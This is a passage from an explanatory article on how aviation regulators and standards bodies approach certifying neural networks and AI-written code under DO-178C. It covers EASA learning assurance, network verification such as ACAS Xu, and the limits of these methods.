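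Three short statements also leave a lot to judgement. DO-178C sets out the reviews and tests an assessor will expect. Under the three statements, two assessors could disagree about how much evidence of intent is enough. The applicant would probably need an assurance case explaining why its evidence is sufficient, and the authority would need staff able to find weaknesses in that case. Boeing's engineers and the FAA both accepted the assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS, so a requirement to demonstrate intent might not have changed their minds.

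As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued general guidance that accepts the Overarching Properties in place of DO-178C. Applicants may still propose them as an alternative method, though in Europe only for one product at a time. Most companies therefore have little reason to be the first to use them, particularly if their staff, tools and suppliers are already organised around DO-178C.

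## Can machine-learned components and AI-written code be certified?

A neural network that runs on the aircraft is much harder to certify than ordinary code written by an AI model. Under DO-178C, people write requirements for what a program should do and then check the code against them. They can check AI-written code the same way. But a neural network gets its behaviour from data, so reviewers have little to check it against.

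### Why a neural network doesn't fit DO-178C

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this in several layers. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs match a large set of examples.

Suppose engineers replaced the formula for the elevator limit with a network trained on thousands of pairs of airspeed and limit. They could keep the high-level requirement that the limit stay between 10 and 25 degrees. But no low-level requirement would explain why one weight is 0.037 and not 0.038, so a reviewer couldn't trace the weight to one. The reviewer would learn just as little from code coverage, because the network runs on a short loop of multiplications and additions that would be the same if the weights were random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note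 in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, also stress that a trained network is not random. Once its weights are frozen, it responds consistently to similar inputs. The difficulty is showing that it responds correctly to inputs unlike its training examples, such as a runway in unusual light.

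### What regulators ask for instead

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will work and shows that the examples cover them and are correctly labelled. The applicant then tests the network on separate data, sets a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs, and checks that it stays stable under small disturbances. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from examples before they enter service, and none at Level A or B.

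Testing alone cannot justify those levels for either a neural network or ordinary code. Reviews that trace requirements to code give a separate reason for confidence in ordinary code, but nobody can review a network's weights in that way.

EASA already applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra rules for a novel feature of one product. General rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's replies were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its guidance, which adds networks that learn by trial and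 reward, and automation that may run with no human present.

The FAA has begun to address machine learning through individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and the FAA will begin with learned systems in less critical roles. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence could show compliance.

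That network is Level D, like the Windows NT product described earlier, so the agreement is a useful precedent for advice to pilots but has little bearing on flight control.

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which would fit between ARP4754 and DO-178C. Engineers would first specify, train and verify the network, then implement it as ordinary software under DO-178C. The first edition covers only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

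The FAA has doubts about the draft because the draft concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for things such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This position is reasonable because, although the FAA relies on the development process for ordinary software, a new training process has no track record.

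### Copying a trained network onto a flight computer

Engineers usually train a neural network on powerful computers and then rewrite it for a small avionics processor. The rewritten network may give slightly different answers because a different compiler or processor may add numbers in a different order. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c).

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, worked out how much difference is acceptable. An exact copy would be safe but expensive, because engineers would have to reproduce every detail of training software that changes regularly. The researchers require instead that every property verified on the trained network still hold for the copy. If f is the true answer, f₁ the trained network's and f₂ the copy's, then

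|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its designers allowed a maximum error of 1.0, and the trained network's largest error on 4,288 samples was 0.55, which left the copy a margin of about 0.44. Other measures left smaller margins, and the strictest was a score for how closely the estimates follow the true values. The network needed 0.83 and scored 0.841, so the copy could differ by no more than 0.008.

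| How the copy stores numbers | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit whole numbers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit whole numbers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit whole numbers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit whole numbers | 0.03 | No |

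On the avionics processor, the difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin. The other rows come from tests on a server. Once engineers have the margin, they can check a copy against the trained network without knowing the true weights, so this step fits DO-178C well. The differences were measured only on a sample, though Valot and colleagues suggest that later work might prove the limit for all inputs. A faithful copy also reproduces any mistake the network learned.

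### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of another aircraft to advise the drone to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is large for an avionics computer. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

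In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called a solver to prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network never advises carrying on when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. For some other properties, the solver either found encounters that violated them or ran out of time.

Each network has 300 neurons, the units that do the adding. A neuron passes on its total if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If engineers knew which neurons output zero, the rest would be a simple linear formula. But there are

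2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

combinations, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Levy and Perl point out that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, though newer solvers have proved some properties of larger networks.

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because each network has only five inputs and its output can be compared with the right answer in the table. Collins's cruise network could be compared with a conventional algorithm in the same way. A network that detects runways in camera images has perhaps a million inputs, and no one can define exactly what a runway looks like in terms of those inputs. Proofs also cover only the properties that someone thought to state. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026),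 the final report of a US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for collision avoidance and autonomous flight control.

### Ordinary code written by an AI model

DO-178C does not restrict who or what may write code. An applicant may use code from a language model if the evidence meets every objective for the software's level. EASA (2026) took a similar view of AI-based tools in general, without mentioning code, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on unverified output in safety-related work, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. In 2024 the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents, according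 to Urban Air Mobility News.

Qualifying the language model is not realistic at Level A. The model would have to meet TQL-1, the strictest level, but it is a neural network with billions of weights, and its output varies because it normally picks each word partly at random. Engineers can turn off the randomness and keep one version of the model, but it may then repeat the same mistake. Any update would also reopen the question of qualification. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a changed tool needs requalification under DO-330, and that even when a tool is only moved to a new environment, the applicant has to show that the old evidence still applies. The applicant therefore has to verify the generated code, as it would a compiler's output.

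The rule that code and its low-level tests must have different authors is harder to apply. If a requirement for the elevator limit doesn't specify indicated or true airspeed, a model might write code that uses true airspeed. If the same model writes the tests, they may well use true airspeed too, and then every test will pass with full coverage. Writing the tests in a new session doesn't remove this risk, because the model is the same. A model from another company may help, but Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes even at different universities, and models trained on much the same text could too. An applicant would be safer having a person work out the expected results from the requirement.

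Human review takes just as long however quickly a model writes the code. If a reviewer can check 100 lines an hour (an invented figure), reading 100,000 lines once takes 1,000 hours. Rapita Systems estimates that writing code is only 5% of the total effort, so automating all of it would reduce the total by 5%. Larger reductions would require using AI for requirements, tests and reviews, which are the checks meant to catch the model's mistakes.

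One experiment shows how a simple automatic check can help. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for a program to calculate checksums, which reveal whether data changed in transit. Umer specified full compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long.

| Chatbot | Rule violations | Did it build? |
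|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 25 | Yes |
| Gemini | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes |

These chatbots date from the time of GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about models in late 2026. One request for one short program is also a small sample, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of example data. The checking method is still useful. An analysis tool listed every violation automatically, and ChatGPT corrected the code when Umer showed it one of them. Such a tool can check most coding rules, but not whether 10 degrees is the right limit.

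### Specifications and proofs with a separate checker

Language models may be more useful for writing material that another program can check. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) used a model to write formal specifications for existing C functions, which the tool Frama-C then tried to prove. It focused on the part of the specification that states which memory a function may change and what the new values depend on. Ordinary program analysis works out the essential facts, the model writes the full specification around them, and the system rejects any attempt that weakens them. The part about memory changes was free of errors for 78 of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about a third for the best earlier method.

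The same work shows that a function can be proved correct against its specification and still return a wrong answer. The function adds two numbers from a list, say 3 and 5, and stores the total at a place the caller chooses. It first copies the 3 there and then adds the second number. If the caller chooses the place that holds the 5, the function overwrites it and returns 6 instead of 8. Frama-C had fully proved this function against a specification from the earlier method. The proof was valid, but the specification did not require the total to be stored in a different place from the second number.

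With this arrangement, an applicant does not have to trust the model's reasoning, since the checker will reject a wrong proof. The applicant would qualify the checker, which generates no flight code, and could then seek credit under DO-333. Someone must still confirm that the specification matches the requirement. Zhou and colleagues derive their specifications from the code, so the specifications describe what the code does. Suppose the tail could bear only 9 degrees but the programmer had left the old factor of 0.75 in the formula. A model could copy 0.75 into the specification, and the checker would confirm that the code meets it. DO-178C forbids testers to derive tests from the code for the same reason. For certification, the model would have to derive the specification from the low-level requirements.

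### Aviation as a model for AI regulation

Two papers from 2026 propose regulating AI in general with methods borrowed from aviation. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical tool would then estimate whether an AI system stays below that figure. The tool makes many small random changes to an input, records the score of the system's highest-scoring wrong answer for each one, fits a bell curve to those scores, and calculates how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It does not need access to the system's weights. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

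Requiring an authority to state how much risk it accepts would improve on rules that require "safety" without a number. Levy and Perl's comparison with aviation is weaker. They cite the limit of one in a billion for flight control as proof that regulators can verify such thresholds, but DO-178C does not measure whether software meets that limit. It would also be hard to measure with their tool. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while 10,000 samples typically reach only about four. Results beyond that range would have to be extrapolated, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve.

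Zietsman accepts that DO-178C breaks down for AI systems and applies its principles to the documents that govern them, such as the standing instructions given to an AI agent. Each document would link its claims to evidence, define what counts as proof, and specify when the document expires. These practices are sensible and take little effort, but Zietsman is promoting a framework of this kind. A complete document also does not ensure that a model follows it, whereas requirements in aviation are useful because engineers can show that the code meets them.

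Aviation has not yet applied its own method to the most critical AI, and this is the strongest reason for doubt. Its safety record comes from software with a narrow job that people could specify in advance, and nobody can write such a specification for a general-purpose model meant to answer any question. Even for small networks with fixed weights, EASA and the standards committee have stopped at Level C. A regulator who followed their example closely would, for now, keep AI out of uses where a mistake could kill someone.
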